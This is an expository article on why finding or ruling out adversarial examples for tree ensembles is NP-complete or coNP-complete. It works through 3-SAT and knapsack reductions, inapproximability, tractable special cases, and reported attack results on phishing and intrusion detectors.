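# Why attacking or verifying tree ensembles is computationally hard, and what exact and approximate methods trade

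## What is being computed when a tree ensemble is attacked or verified?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each internal node of a tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number (x1 ≤ 4, say), and the result decides which branch the input takes. The path ends at a leaf that holds a number. An input reaches one leaf in each of the K trees, and its score is the sum of those K leaf values. With two classes, the sign of the score gives the label. With more classes, each class has its own score and the largest one gives the label.

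The two common kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles. Random forest training fits the trees independently and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost is best known for, fits the trees in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the sum so far. The difference matters little for what follows, because an average is just the sum divided by the number of trees, K, and has the same sign.

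Security teams use tree ensembles to flag phishing pages and hostile network traffic, where the person who supplies the input often wants it to be mislabeled. An adversarial example for an input x is a second input that receives a different label from x. Attacking the model at x means finding an adversarial example close to x, and verifying it means proving that none exists within a given distance of x.

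### Leaf boxes, leaf tuples and a small example

Since each test involves a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned box, the leaf box. It is a product of intervals (l, r], one per feature, where each end is either a threshold on the path to the leaf or infinite. (Trees that test several features in one node would give slanted regions, but ensembles seldom use them, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) note in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*.)

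A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf from each tree. It is valid if some input reaches all of its leaves, meaning that the K leaf boxes have a point in common. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses this definition, but *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls a tuple valid only if some input within a given radius of x reaches all of its leaves.

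Three small trees over two features are enough to show everything at work:

| Tree | First leaf | Second leaf | Third leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 ≤ 4: −2 | x1 > 4, x2 ≤ 3: +2 | x1 > 4, x2 > 3: −1 |
| B | x2 ≤ 3: −2 | x2 > 3, x1 ≤ 4: +2 | x2 > 3, x1 > 4: −1 |
| C | x1 > 6: +1 | x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≤ 9: −1 | x1 ≤ 6, x2 > 9: +4 |

The thresholds 4 and 6 on x1, and 3 and 9 on x2, cut the plane into nine cells. Within a cell no test changes its result, so the score is constant. Laid out like a map, with the contributions of A, B and C in that order, the scores are:

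| | x1 ≤ 4 | 4 < x1 ≤ 6 | x1 > 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 > 9 | −2 + 2 + 4 = +4 | −1 − 1 + 4 = +2 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| 3 < x2 ≤ 9 | −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| x2 ≤ 3 | −2 − 2 − 1 = −5 | +2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | +2 − 2 + 1 = +1 |

The input to attack is (2, 2), in the bottom left cell. Its score is −5, so its label is negative.

Three trees with three leaves each give 27 leaf tuples, but only 8 are valid. Conflicts between trees A and B rule out 15. For instance, the leaf worth +2 in A needs x2 ≤ 3, while the leaf worth +2 in B needs x2 > 3, so no input reaches both. Conflicts with tree C rule out four more. The nine cells give only eight valid tuples because the two right-hand cells with x2 > 3 reach the same three leaves. Without the validity requirement, one could maximize the score by picking the best leaf of each tree separately. That would give 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, a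 score that no input attains.

### The smallest change that flips the label

Write f(x) for the label of x. The minimal adversarial perturbation of x is

r* = min ‖δ‖ over all changes δ with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where the bars stand for a norm, the measure of a change's size. Four are in use. The ℓ0 norm counts the features changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck), ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

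A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the norm. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ℓ∞ is useless when every feature is 0 or 1, because every change has size 1. They also trained a boosted model to resist ℓ0 changes. It became harder to evade in ℓ0 than any other model they tested, but easier to evade than the original boosted model in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The cells turn this minimisation over infinitely many inputs into a finite one. In each feature, the gap between an input and a box is zero if the input's value lies in the box's interval (l, r], and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end. The distance from the input to the box is the norm of these gaps, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of features. r* is the smallest distance from the input to the box of any valid leaf tuple whose score has the other sign.

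Three cells in the example have positive scores. In ℓ∞, the two with x2 > 9 are at distance 7 from (2, 2). The third, with x1 > 6 and x2 ≤ 3, is at distance 4, because x1 has to rise from 2 to 6 and x2 can stay at 2. So r* = 4. Because only one feature changes, r* is also 4 in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and it is 1 in ℓ0.

The point (6, 2) still satisfies x1 ≤ 6 and scores −1; the score becomes +1 only when x1 exceeds 6. Every ℓ∞ ball of radius greater than 4 therefore contains an adversarial example, but the ball of radius 4 does not, so r* = 4 is an infimum that no actual change attains. In the other direction the boundary is included, so lowering x1 from 7 to exactly 6 flips the label of (7, 2). Kantchelian and colleagues handle the boundary in their code by stepping 10⁻⁴ past the threshold, and in practice nobody worries about it further.

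Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe the obvious exact algorithm, which finds the closest point to x in every region with a different label and keeps the nearest of these points. This is quick for one tree, but T trees with L leaves each can produce up to L^T regions. Even a modest ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has 8^100 leaf tuples, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of them will be invalid, as 19 of the 27 are here, but the bound suggests why listing every region is impractical.

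The two-class case also covers models with more classes. Chen and colleagues take the current class and one rival, pool their trees, and flip the signs of the leaf values in one class's trees, so that the sign of the pooled sum depends on which class scores higher. This gives a two-class problem with 2K trees. Solving it for each rival and taking the smallest answer gives r*.

### The same question at a fixed radius

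Often we don't need r* itself. In the second form of the problem, we fix a radius ε and decide whether there is an input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). If we can answer this correctly for every ε, we can find r* by binary search. In the example, suppose we know that r* lies between 0 and 8. The answer is no at ε = 4, so r* lies between 4 and 8. It is then yes at 6, 5 and 4.5, and the interval closes in on 4. Chen and colleagues use ten such steps in their experiments, which would narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. The two forms are equally hard, up to the small factor of the number of steps.

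The fixed-radius form also adapts easily to attackers who can change some features less than others. In ℓ∞ the permitted inputs form a box around x, and its sides can have different lengths. A feature that the attacker cannot change gets a side of length zero. If the attacker could not change x1 in the example, a positive score would require raising x2 past 9, and the smallest change would grow from 4 to 7.

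The complexity classes P and NP consist of yes-or-no problems like the fixed-radius question. P contains those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems but need not be a yes-or-no problem. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the fixed-radius question for tree ensembles is NP-complete, so computing r* is NP-hard.

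An adversarial example is itself the proof of a "yes" answer, and it can be checked by running it through the K trees, looking at the sign of the output, and measuring its distance from the original input. No single input can prove a "no" answer, because the claim covers every input in the ball, and no one knows a general kind of proof that would always be short.

### Bounds from above and from below

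That asymmetry explains how the practical methods divide. An exact method returns r*, or a correct yes or no at a given radius, but may take very long. An attack produces an adversarial example, usually quickly, but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest one, so its distance is an upper bound on r*. In the worked example, an attack that stops at (2, 10), where the score is +4, establishes that r* ≤ 8, while the true value is 4.

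An incomplete verifier gives lower bounds on r*. It either proves that a radius is safe or returns "unknown". A proof that ε = 2 is safe gives r* ≥ 2, which together with the attack above leaves 2 ≤ r* ≤ 8. An "unknown" at ε = 3 would not tighten these bounds, because the method may be too crude to prove that a safe radius is safe, as it would be here.

Attacks and verifiers also bracket robust accuracy at ε, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly for every change of size at most ε. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and an attack fails to break is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share that a verifier proves safe is a lower bound.

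An attack does not supply a lower bound. If it finds nothing within radius ε, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have been bad. Bad searches are common with tree ensembles because the gradient, the standard tool for attacking neural networks, does not work on them. A neural network's score generally varies with the input, so an attacker can use the gradient, the list of the score's rates of change in each feature, to choose which way to move the input. A tree ensemble's score is flat inside each cell. At (2, 2), both rates of change are zero, and any shift of less than 1 in either feature leaves the score at −5. At the thresholds, the score jumps and the gradient does not exist.

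Taking bigger steps does not solve the problem. From (2, 2), raising x1 just past 4 lifts the score to −1, and so does raising x2 just past 3, so both features look equally promising. But doing both lowers the score to −3. If both features rise by equal amounts, the score goes to −1, then −3, then back to −1, and never becomes positive however far they rise. Raising x1 alone does make it positive if the increase is large enough, but nothing close to the input shows this.

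Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how badly this can mislead. They trained an XGBoost model with 200 trees to recognise phishing pages, with 98.1% accuracy on unmodified inputs. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by nudging one feature at a time and dividing the change in the model's loss by the size of the nudge. Inside a cell the loss doesn't change, so the estimated gradient is zero. Averaged over ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, the model's accuracy was almost unchanged under ZOO, at 98.0%, but fell to 36.2% under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps didn't change its result. The gap was much smaller for a random forest on the same data, which averaged 91.5% under ZOO and 79.3% under Square Attack.

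These are single runs on 300 test inputs, so I would not rely on small differences between the figures. The two attacks also had different query budgets, though by the stated protocol the difference favoured ZOO, which had 20 × (48 + 1) = 980 queries against 150. I would not dismiss a gap of 60 points on these grounds, and anyone who had run only the first attack would have reported a very robust model. Even the 36.2% is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better search could push the figure lower.

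An attack can also fail without being weak. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect hostile network traffic, allowing changes to 42 of the 82 features. The first search moved one feature at a time to either end of its permitted range. At the largest radius, 0.5, the models still caught 99.8% and 99.3% of the modified attack traffic, respectively. Such a search can miss a cell in the middle of the range, so Zaro wrote a second one that tries values on both sides of the model's thresholds. Detection stayed above 99%. Some combination of changes might still have succeeded where changes to one feature at a time did not, and no further heuristic could have settled the question.

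An exact method, run on samples of the traffic at radii 0.2 and 0.5, found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 inputs undecided, presumably mostly because time ran out. Counting the undecided inputs as evasions gives a lower bound on the detection rate, and counting them as safe gives an upper bound. At radius 0.5, the forest detects between 98.8% and 99.3% of the traffic under any permitted change, and XGBoost detects between 99.3% and 99.7%. The second search had already reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 99.2%, which is below the exact method's lower bound, so the two runs cannot have scored the same inputs under the same constraints. But the discrepancy is a fraction of a percentage point, and the robustness in this case looks real. Zaro suspects, but has not tested, that many of the models' splits use features that the attacker was not allowed to change.

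## Why is one tree easy and a sum of trees NP-complete?

For a single decision tree, finding r* takes one pass over the leaves. All inputs in a leaf's box get the same value, so the closest adversarial example lies in the closest box with the other label.

Chen and colleagues compute each leaf's box on the way down the tree. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test splits the current box in two by moving one end of one interval. The algorithm measures the distance from x to the box of every leaf with the other label and keeps the smallest. For a tree with n nodes and d features, this takes time proportional to n × d. They reduce this to time proportional to n by updating a running distance at each test.

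In tree A from the worked example, with the input (2, 2) and the ℓ∞ norm, the first test is x1 ≤ 4. The input passes it, so the leaf worth −2 is at distance 0. The other branch requires x1 to rise past 4, which brings the running distance to 2. The next test on that branch is x2 ≤ 3. The input already passes it, so the leaf worth +2 is also at distance 2. Reaching the leaf worth −1 also requires x2 to rise by 1, but the larger of the two changes is still 2. Only the leaf worth +2 has the other label, so r* = 2 for tree A alone. The same procedure gives 1 for tree B and 4 for tree C.

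The other norms need a little more care because a path can test the same feature twice. If a path requires x1 > 4 and later x1 > 6, the ℓ1 distance from x1 = 2 is 4, not the 2 + 4 that comes from adding the distances for each test. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this double counting by measuring the distance to the box defined by all the tests on the path, which works for every norm from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) points out that the same approach works for trees with slanted splits. The search still finds the closest point in each leaf's region and keeps the closest of these, and only the calculation inside each region changes.

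### Leaves that exclude each other

The algorithm relies on a single leaf determining the label. In a sum of trees, the label depends on K leaves, one from each tree, and choosing a leaf in one tree restricts the choice in the others. In the example, tree A turns positive once x1 passes 4, and tree B turns positive once x2 passes 3. Making both changes together makes neither tree positive, because no input reaches a +2 leaf in both A and B.

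*On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a heuristic that still solves the problem for each tree separately. (A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have altered the model's decision, so finding one is much the same problem as finding an attack.) The heuristic computes the changes that flip individual trees, tests each one on the whole ensemble, and keeps the smallest that works. It may find nothing, because a change that flips one tree can also alter the predictions of the others. In the example it happens to succeed. The changes that flip A and B leave the total at −1, but raising x1 past 6 to flip C also flips the sum, at the correct distance of 4.

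The single-tree algorithm becomes exact again if we merge the three trees into one. We attach a copy of tree B to every leaf of tree A, attach a copy of tree C to every leaf of the result, and delete the leaves with empty boxes. The merged tree has eight leaves, one for each valid leaf tuple, and each leaf holds the total score. The algorithm then returns 4. It still runs in time linear in the size of the tree, but that size can grow exponentially with K.

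Kantchelian and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for every ensemble, even if it avoids merging the trees.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Its input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins up to three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

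Kantchelian and colleagues translate a formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m trees. The ensemble has one feature per variable, and xi > 0.5 means that variable i is true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's variables in turn. As soon as a literal is true, the path ends at a leaf with value +1. The only path on which all the literals are false ends at a leaf with value −m.

If an assignment makes every clause true, each tree contributes +1 and the score is m. If it makes any clause false, that clause's tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees add at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. The ensemble's score is therefore positive exactly when the features encode a satisfying assignment.

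Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b), with x1 for a and x2 for b. Here m = 3:

| Tree | Clause | Leaf worth −3 | All other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | not a or b | x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | not a or not b | x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.5 | +1 |

The two thresholds cut the plane into four cells, one for each assignment:

| | x1 ≤ 0.5 (a false) | x1 > 0.5 (a true) |
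|---|---|---|
| x2 > 0.5 (b true) | 1 + 1 + 1 = +3 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 |
| x2 ≤ 0.5 (b false) | −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 |

Only the top left cell is positive, and it corresponds to the only satisfying assignment, "a false, b true". Adding a fourth clause, (a or not b), rules that assignment out. With m = 4, every cell makes exactly one clause false and scores −4 + 3 = −1. The new ensemble gives every input in the plane the same label, so no adversarial example exists at any distance.

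Clauses with two literals keep the tables small, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists for formulas that contain only such clauses, so the proof needs clauses with three. Each three-literal clause becomes a tree with three tests and four leaves, and translating the whole formula takes time proportional to its length. A polynomial-time algorithm for tree ensembles would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

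The reduction also shows that the difficulty comes from clauses sharing variables. A single clause with three variables is easy to satisfy, since seven of the eight assignments satisfy it. But an assignment that satisfies one clause can falsify another, just as moving into a good leaf of tree A rules out the good leaf of tree B.

### What the reduction proves

For a sum of trees, deciding whether any input has a positive score is NP-complete even with no limit on distance, so changing the norm can't make the general problem easier. For one tree, the same problem only requires checking whether any leaf has a positive value.

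To get the fixed-radius problem, start from the input with every feature at 0 and choose a radius large enough to reach every assignment. With n variables, a radius of 1 is enough in ℓ∞, and n is enough in ℓ0 and ℓ1. (If the starting input already has a positive score, setting every variable to false satisfies the formula, and there is nothing left to decide.)

Many other hardness results follow from the hardness of deciding whether a model gives every input the same label. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, call this the homogeneous model problem and use it to prove that several kinds of explanation are hard to compute, for ensembles and for some single models.

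The problem is hard even when each tree has only three tests. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove more generally that ensembles remain hard to explain when every tree has constant size. Limiting the number of trees, however, is one of the restrictions that make an exact answer fast to compute.

The hardness does not depend on binary features either. Most complexity results for counterfactual explanations assume binary features, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes continuous features as largely unexplored. For tree ensembles, the reduction covers both cases because the score depends only on which side of 0.5 each feature is on.

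The same reduction works for a random forest if the leaf values are rescaled. Leaves in a random forest often hold class probabilities, and the forest predicts the positive class if their average exceeds 0.5. Rescaling changes −m to 0 and +1 to 0.5 + 1/(2m). With three clauses, the leaves then hold 0 and 2/3, and their average is 2/3 if every clause is true and at most 4/9 if any is false.

Other forests take a majority vote, in which every tree's vote has the same weight. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) gives a reduction for this case. It adds m constant trees that always vote 0 to the m clause trees, so the vote is tied exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. With m − 1 constant trees instead, class 1 wins by one vote if the assignment satisfies the formula and loses otherwise.

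### Why "this input is robust" is coNP-complete

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within radius ε is NP-complete. Deciding the opposite, whether the input is robust at radius ε, is therefore coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. This class consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. For robustness, an adversarial example is such a proof.

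Many papers call both problems NP-complete. Wang and colleagues apply the term to verification, which they define as deciding whether every change within the radius keeps the label. But in their proof for one restricted kind of ensemble, "YES" means that a successful attack exists, which is the version of the problem in NP. Chen and colleagues ask whether an adversarial example exists, so "NP-complete" fits their yes-or-no problem. They also apply it to computing r*, where "NP-hard" would be correct.

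For models with binary features, Bassan and colleagues distinguish two problems. In a tree ensemble, deciding whether changing at most d features can flip the label is NP-complete. Deciding whether the label stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest take any values is coNP-complete. Both problems take polynomial time for a single tree. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) also proves the coNP-completeness result for random forests, by a reduction from the validity problem (deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment).

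The mix-up is harmless for running time, because an algorithm that solves one problem solves the other by swapping "yes" and "no". It matters for proofs because if every robust input had a short, quickly checkable proof of robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most researchers believe they are not. If they are right, any method that proves robustness must either fail on some robust inputs or produce proofs that are very long or very slow to check.

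### Why no fast method can guarantee a good approximation

An attacker may not need the smallest change. A fast attack that always found a change no larger than ten times r* would be useful. NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out such an attack, since many NP-hard problems have good approximation algorithms.

The reduction as it stands rules out such a guarantee, but only because it makes finding any adversarial example hard. The ensemble it builds has an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an attack that always found an example when one existed would solve 3-SAT. Attackers of trained models rarely face this problem, because they usually have an input with the other label, such as a training example from the other class, and want a closer one.

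The reduction extends directly to this situation if we add one feature, z, and one tree that outputs m² + 1 if z > M and 0 otherwise, where M is a number to choose later. Each of the m clause trees contributes at least −m, so their sum is at least −m². Every input with z > M therefore has a positive score, which makes an adversarial example easy to construct by making z large enough. When z ≤ M, the new tree adds 0 and the score is the same as before.

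We again start from the input with every feature at 0 and assume its label is negative. If the formula is satisfiable, raising the right features just past 0.5 flips the label, so r* = 0.5 in ℓ∞. If it is unsatisfiable, only changing z can flip the label, so r* = M. With M = 1,000, r* is 0.5 for the three-clause formula above and 1,000 after the fourth clause is added.

Suppose some polynomial-time attack always returned an adversarial example at most c times as far away as the closest one, for a fixed c of at least 1. Set M = c. For a satisfiable formula, the attack would return an example at most about c/2 away, which is less than M. Its value of z would be below M, so its other features would encode a satisfying assignment. For an unsatisfiable formula, the returned example would lie farther away than M. Comparing the distance with M would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so no such attack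 exists unless P = NP.

The same ensembles also rule out a fast verifier that always proves a radius of at least r*/c. With M = c, such a verifier would prove a radius of at least 1 whenever the formula was unsatisfiable. It could never prove more than 0.5 for a satisfiable formula, because an adversarial example lies just beyond that distance. The radius it proved would therefore show whether the formula was satisfiable, which would again solve 3-SAT quickly.

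Allowing a larger factor doesn't make the problem easier. A threshold takes only as many symbols to write as it has digits, so M, and with it c, can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Scaling all features to between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, because only the ratio of the two thresholds matters. For example, thresholds of 0.00025 and 0.5 give the same gap as 0.5 and 1,000.

The argument needs small adjustments for the other norms. A satisfying assignment can require changes to all n variables, a distance of up to n/2 in ℓ1 and √n/2 in ℓ2, so M has to be larger by a factor of n or √n, respectively. In ℓ0, changing z would count as a single change however far z moved. We can therefore replace z with a chain of more than c × n features, all of which must exceed 0.5 before the extra tree adds its value to the sum. This makes the tree deep, but its size is still polynomial.

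The closest published theorem appears to be by Artelt and colleagues, who minimize a different objective, the sum of a penalty for missing a desired output and a multiple of the size of the change. For forests that average their trees' outputs, with n nodes in total and binary features, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the minimum, for any polynomial p, unless P = NP. Their proof also builds one tree per clause, but the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas comes from the penalty. A false clause makes the output, and therefore the squared error, enormous, while a satisfying assignment leaves only the term for the size of the change.

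Only inputs that flip the label count toward r*, so this gap disappears. Artelt and colleagues note that their objective becomes the search for the smallest change when the weight on the cost is small enough. Finding the smallest change is therefore a special case of their problem, and a hardness result for the general problem need not hold for a special case. They cite an earlier result about distance itself, by Weng and colleagues (2018), but it concerns neural networks and rules out only approximation factors up to roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

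### Worst-case ensembles and trained ones

All of these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some ensembles, but those may be ensembles that no learner would produce. Kantchelian and colleagues say directly after their proof that the models gradient boosting and random forests produce may be easy to evade in practice.

The ensembles in the reduction are unusual in two ways. One tree can outvote all the others combined, whereas the trees in a boosted model usually make small corrections to a running sum. The positive region can also be tiny. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 cells, and perhaps only one has a positive score, whereas a trained model is fitted to many examples of both classes and usually assigns large regions to each. This difference in region size makes the original theorem less applicable to trained models, but it matters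 less for the extension, where the attacker already has a large positive region and only the nearby one is hard to find.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, considers it a misconception that NP-hard problems can't be solved at scale. Modern satisfiability solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, and he cites work in which exact explanations of random forests were faster to compute than heuristic ones. He concludes that problems of this kind are hardly ever intractable in practice.

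That seems too strong for tree ensembles. The exact method in Zaro's study left some inputs undecided, and *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes exact tools that return an adversarial example, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. The paper attributes the timeouts to the problem's NP-hardness. That is a fair reason to allow for timeouts, but it doesn't explain why a solver times out on a particular model. The theorem doesn't show whether that model is among the hard ones, and a better solver might finish in seconds.

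Artelt and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to average-case performance. An average-case theorem for tree ensembles would need a probability model of the ensembles that learning algorithms produce, which vary with the data, the number of trees and their depth. Without such a model, running a solver on a trained ensemble is the practical way to find out how hard it is to attack or verify exactly.

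## Which restrictions make an exact answer fast?

The 3-SAT reduction needs ensembles with many trees and many features. If either number is fixed, an exact answer takes polynomial time. Chen and colleagues proved this by turning the fixed-radius question into a search in a graph.

The vertices of the graph are the leaves whose boxes an attacker can reach within radius ε of the input. An edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique (a set of vertices with an edge between every two) contains at most one leaf from each tree. A clique of K vertices is therefore a leaf tuple, and in ℓ∞ some input within the radius reaches all of its leaves. An adversarial example exists exactly when the leaf values of some K-clique sum to a score of the opposite sign.

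In the worked example, with input (2, 2) and an ℓ∞ radius of 5, tree C's leaf worth +4 is unreachable because it needs x2 > 9. The other eight leaves form six cliques of three. One of these (+2 from A, −2 from B and +1 from C) has a positive sum, so an adversarial example exists. At radius 4, C's leaf worth +1 is also unreachable. The four remaining cliques have sums of −5, −1, −1 and −3, so no adversarial example exists.

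### Boxes that overlap in pairs

The graph records only which pairs of boxes overlap, but a leaf tuple is valid only if all K boxes share a point. For most shapes, pairwise overlap doesn't guarantee a common point. For instance, any two sides of a triangle meet, but no point lies on all three.

If every two of K boxes overlap, then all K boxes share a point. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap on every feature, so we can consider each feature separately. On a single feature, each box occupies an interval (l, r]. Let L be the largest left end and R the smallest right end. The interval that starts at L overlaps the one that ends at R, so L < R, and any value above L and up to R lies in all K intervals. Choosing one such value for each feature gives a point in all K boxes.

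In ℓ∞, the permitted inputs also form a box, so the same argument applies with that box included, and the common point can lie within the radius. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, every common point may lie outside the radius even when each region is within reach. For example, the regions x1 > 4 and x2 > 4 overlap and are each at ℓ1 distance 2 from (2, 2), but reaching their overlap takes a total change of 4. For these norms, an algorithm has to measure the distance to each clique's common box separately.

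### Few trees or few features

For K trees over d features, with at most n leaves per tree, Chen and colleagues bound the running time by min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}, where O hides constant factors.

The first term is the number of leaf tuples. They take the second from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, but counting cells gives nearly the same result. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 tests, so the ensemble has at most K(n − 1) thresholds. Even if they all fell on one feature, they would cut it into at most Kn intervals. With d features there are at most (Kn)^d cells, and every valid leaf tuple covers at least one of them. Scoring each cell and measuring its distance from the input gives r* in any norm. (The extra factor of 2 in the theorem comes from counting both ends of every box.)

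If K stays at 3 while the trees grow, n³ is a polynomial. If d stays at 2, so is (2Kn)². But when K and d both grow, each term has a growing exponent. That happens in the 3-SAT ensembles, which have one tree per clause and one feature per variable, and it also describes most trained models. The following models come from the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The last two columns assume that every tree has as many leaves as its depth allows:

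| Dataset | Trees | Features | Depth | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 × 10⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| diabetes | 20 | 8 | 5 | 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| HIGGS | 300 | 28 | 8 | 10⁷²² | 10¹⁴⁵ |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 784 | 4 | 10¹²⁰⁴ | 10³⁵³² |

Listing every tuple is practical only for the four-tree model. But these figures are upper bounds, and a small radius lowers them by removing leaves. In the worked example, tree C has only one leaf left at radius 4, which cuts the number of tuples from 27 to 9.

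The exponent d counts only the features that the attacker can change. If the attacker can change only one feature, that feature has at most Kn intervals, and checking them all is quick. For every pixel in images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues examined how far its value could move, with the other pixels fixed, before the label might change. For some pixels, no value changes the label.

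An ℓ0 attacker who may change any k features is also manageable when k is small. There are at most d^k sets of k features, each with at most (Kn)^k cells, so the total number of cells is polynomial for a fixed k, but it still grows quickly. An image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, before counting the cells in each.

### Stumps

A stump is a tree with one test and two leaves. Because each stump tests one feature, the score of a stump ensemble is a sum, g1(x1) + … + gd(xd), where gj is the sum of the outputs of all stumps that test feature j. Changing one feature can therefore change only that feature's term.

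This limits what stumps can represent. In the worked example, raising x1 past 4 adds 4 to the sum of trees A and B when x2 ≤ 3 but subtracts 2 when x2 > 3, which no sum of stumps can do. The same restriction lets an attacker work out the effect of each feature separately, and the only remaining difficulty is how the norm limits changes to several features at once.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of the others. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) therefore find the attacker's best value within ε for each feature separately and add up the results. With T stumps this takes O(T log T) time, mostly for sorting the thresholds.

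The ℓ0 norm counts the changed features, however far each one moves. Wang and colleagues compute the most each feature can contribute, sort the features by that amount, and change the top k.

For any p strictly between 0 and ∞, the sum of |δj|^p over all features must not exceed ε^p. Changes to different features use up different amounts of this limit, so an attacker has to choose which changes are worth making. This is the knapsack problem: given items with weights and values, decide whether some of them have a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. The problem is NP-complete, and Wang and colleagues translate it into a stump ensemble with one stump per item.

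Take three items, a capacity of 6 and a target value of 10:

| Item | Weight | Value | Stump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | +7 if x1 > 3.75, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +5 if x2 > 2.75, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +5 if x3 > 2.75, otherwise 0 |

The ensemble subtracts 9.5 from the sum, for example by spreading it over the leaves, and the input starts at (0, 0, 0) with an ℓ1 radius of 6. Raising x2 and x3 just past their thresholds takes a total change of slightly more than 5.5 and brings the score to +0.5. This corresponds to packing items 2 and 3, which weigh 6 and are worth 10. Item 1 has the most value per unit of weight, but packing it leaves too little room for either of the others. If the target is 11, the ensemble subtracts 10.5 instead, and no change within the radius makes the score positive.

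The choice of norm changes the best attack on this ensemble. With the target at 10, the best attack in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ raises x2 and x3, and r* is 5.5 in ℓ1 and 2.75 in ℓ∞. In ℓ0, r* is 2, and the sorting method picks x1 and one of the others.

The thresholds and the constant in this example differ slightly from those in Wang and colleagues' proof, which fails on ties. They set each threshold exactly at the item's weight, but a feature has to exceed its threshold to change the stump's output. A set of items that exactly fills the knapsack therefore needs a perturbation slightly larger than the radius allows. They also use the target value, D, as the constant, so a set with a total value of exactly D brings the score to 0 without changing its sign. Items 2 and 3 tie in both respects, so no attack would exist under the published construction even though the knapsack problem has a solution.

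The repair works for all whole-number weights and values. It lowers each threshold by less than 1/T and the target by 1/2. A set that exceeds the capacity does so by at least 1, and the lower thresholds reduce its total weight by less than 1, so the total still exceeds the capacity. For other values of p, the thresholds are the p-th roots of the lowered weights, and the radius is the p-th root of the capacity. The gaps are large enough to allow rounding these roots to finitely many digits.

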